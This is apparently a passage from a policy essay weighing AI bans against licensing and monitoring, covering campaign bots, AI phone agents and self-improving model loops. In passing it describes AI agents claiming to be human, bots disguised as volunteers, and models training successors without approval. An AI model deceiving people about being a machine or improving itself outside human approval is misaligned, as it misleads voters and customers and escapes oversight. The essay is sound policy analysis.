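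Large companies may also lobby for rules that are too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a leaked draft from Anthropic put the company's business interests ahead of safety and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

A ban on AI electioneering is the best test of whether bans give officials too much power. If the law exempted neutral comparisons of candidates, a government appointee might have to decide whether an assistant's answer about the president's opponent was fair. Suleyman's ban on all comparisons would leave less room for abuse, but voters would lose more information. A ban on canvassing bots would not require officials to judge whether answers were fair.

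Officials can also have too much power without a ban. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July. LawAI criticises this as ad hoc power without due process and wants legislation to fix it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* states that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases using unspecified criteria. A law with published limits and a right of appeal could give officials less discretion than they have now.

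Some governments would rather not create new regulators. According to Forkast, in September the G20 endorsed principles that favour existing, sector-specific rules. Election commissions and consumer protection agencies could enforce limits on campaign bots and fake people, but no existing regulator clearly has the skills to inspect AI research.

### The case for bans

Casar complains that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", according to Common Dreams. That comparison supports licences better than bans, since cities let food trucks operate if they pass inspection. Supporters of a ban have to explain why inspection isn't enough for AI.

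One argument for a ban is that it can draw a clearer line. This holds quite well for fake people. A company that sells AI telephone agents can easily understand a rule that its product must never claim to be human, and to follow it, the company does not have to predict whether a particular lie will hurt someone. The line is less clear for people who let AI rewrite their messages, so a ban would need to exempt them.

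Supporters also expect bans to be easier to enforce, and they are probably right about openly automated canvassing. If a campaign may not use bots to persuade voters, one recorded call is good evidence of a violation. If bots are allowed as long as they disclose their purpose, an inspector has to check what they said in perhaps 50,000 different conversations. But the advantage largely disappears if the campaign disguises its bot as a volunteer, because under either rule investigators would have to prove that a machine was speaking.

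Bans also let a government act before harm occurs, which matters most for self-improvement. Anthropic's draft bill would apply only if at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Regulators might struggle to show that a research process with no victims met that threshold. Under a ban on closed loops, they would only need to show that a model had designed and trained its successor without the required approval.

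A ban would also stop research that would have turned out to be harmless. In the earlier example of inherited flaws, ten generations of models would avoid such a flaw about 82% of the time. Supporters accept this loss because nobody could identify the safe cases in advance, and a mistake in the other 18% might be irreversible. Someone who thinks the true risk is a hundredth of that, or that people could still correct the flaw later, has good reason to prefer monitoring.
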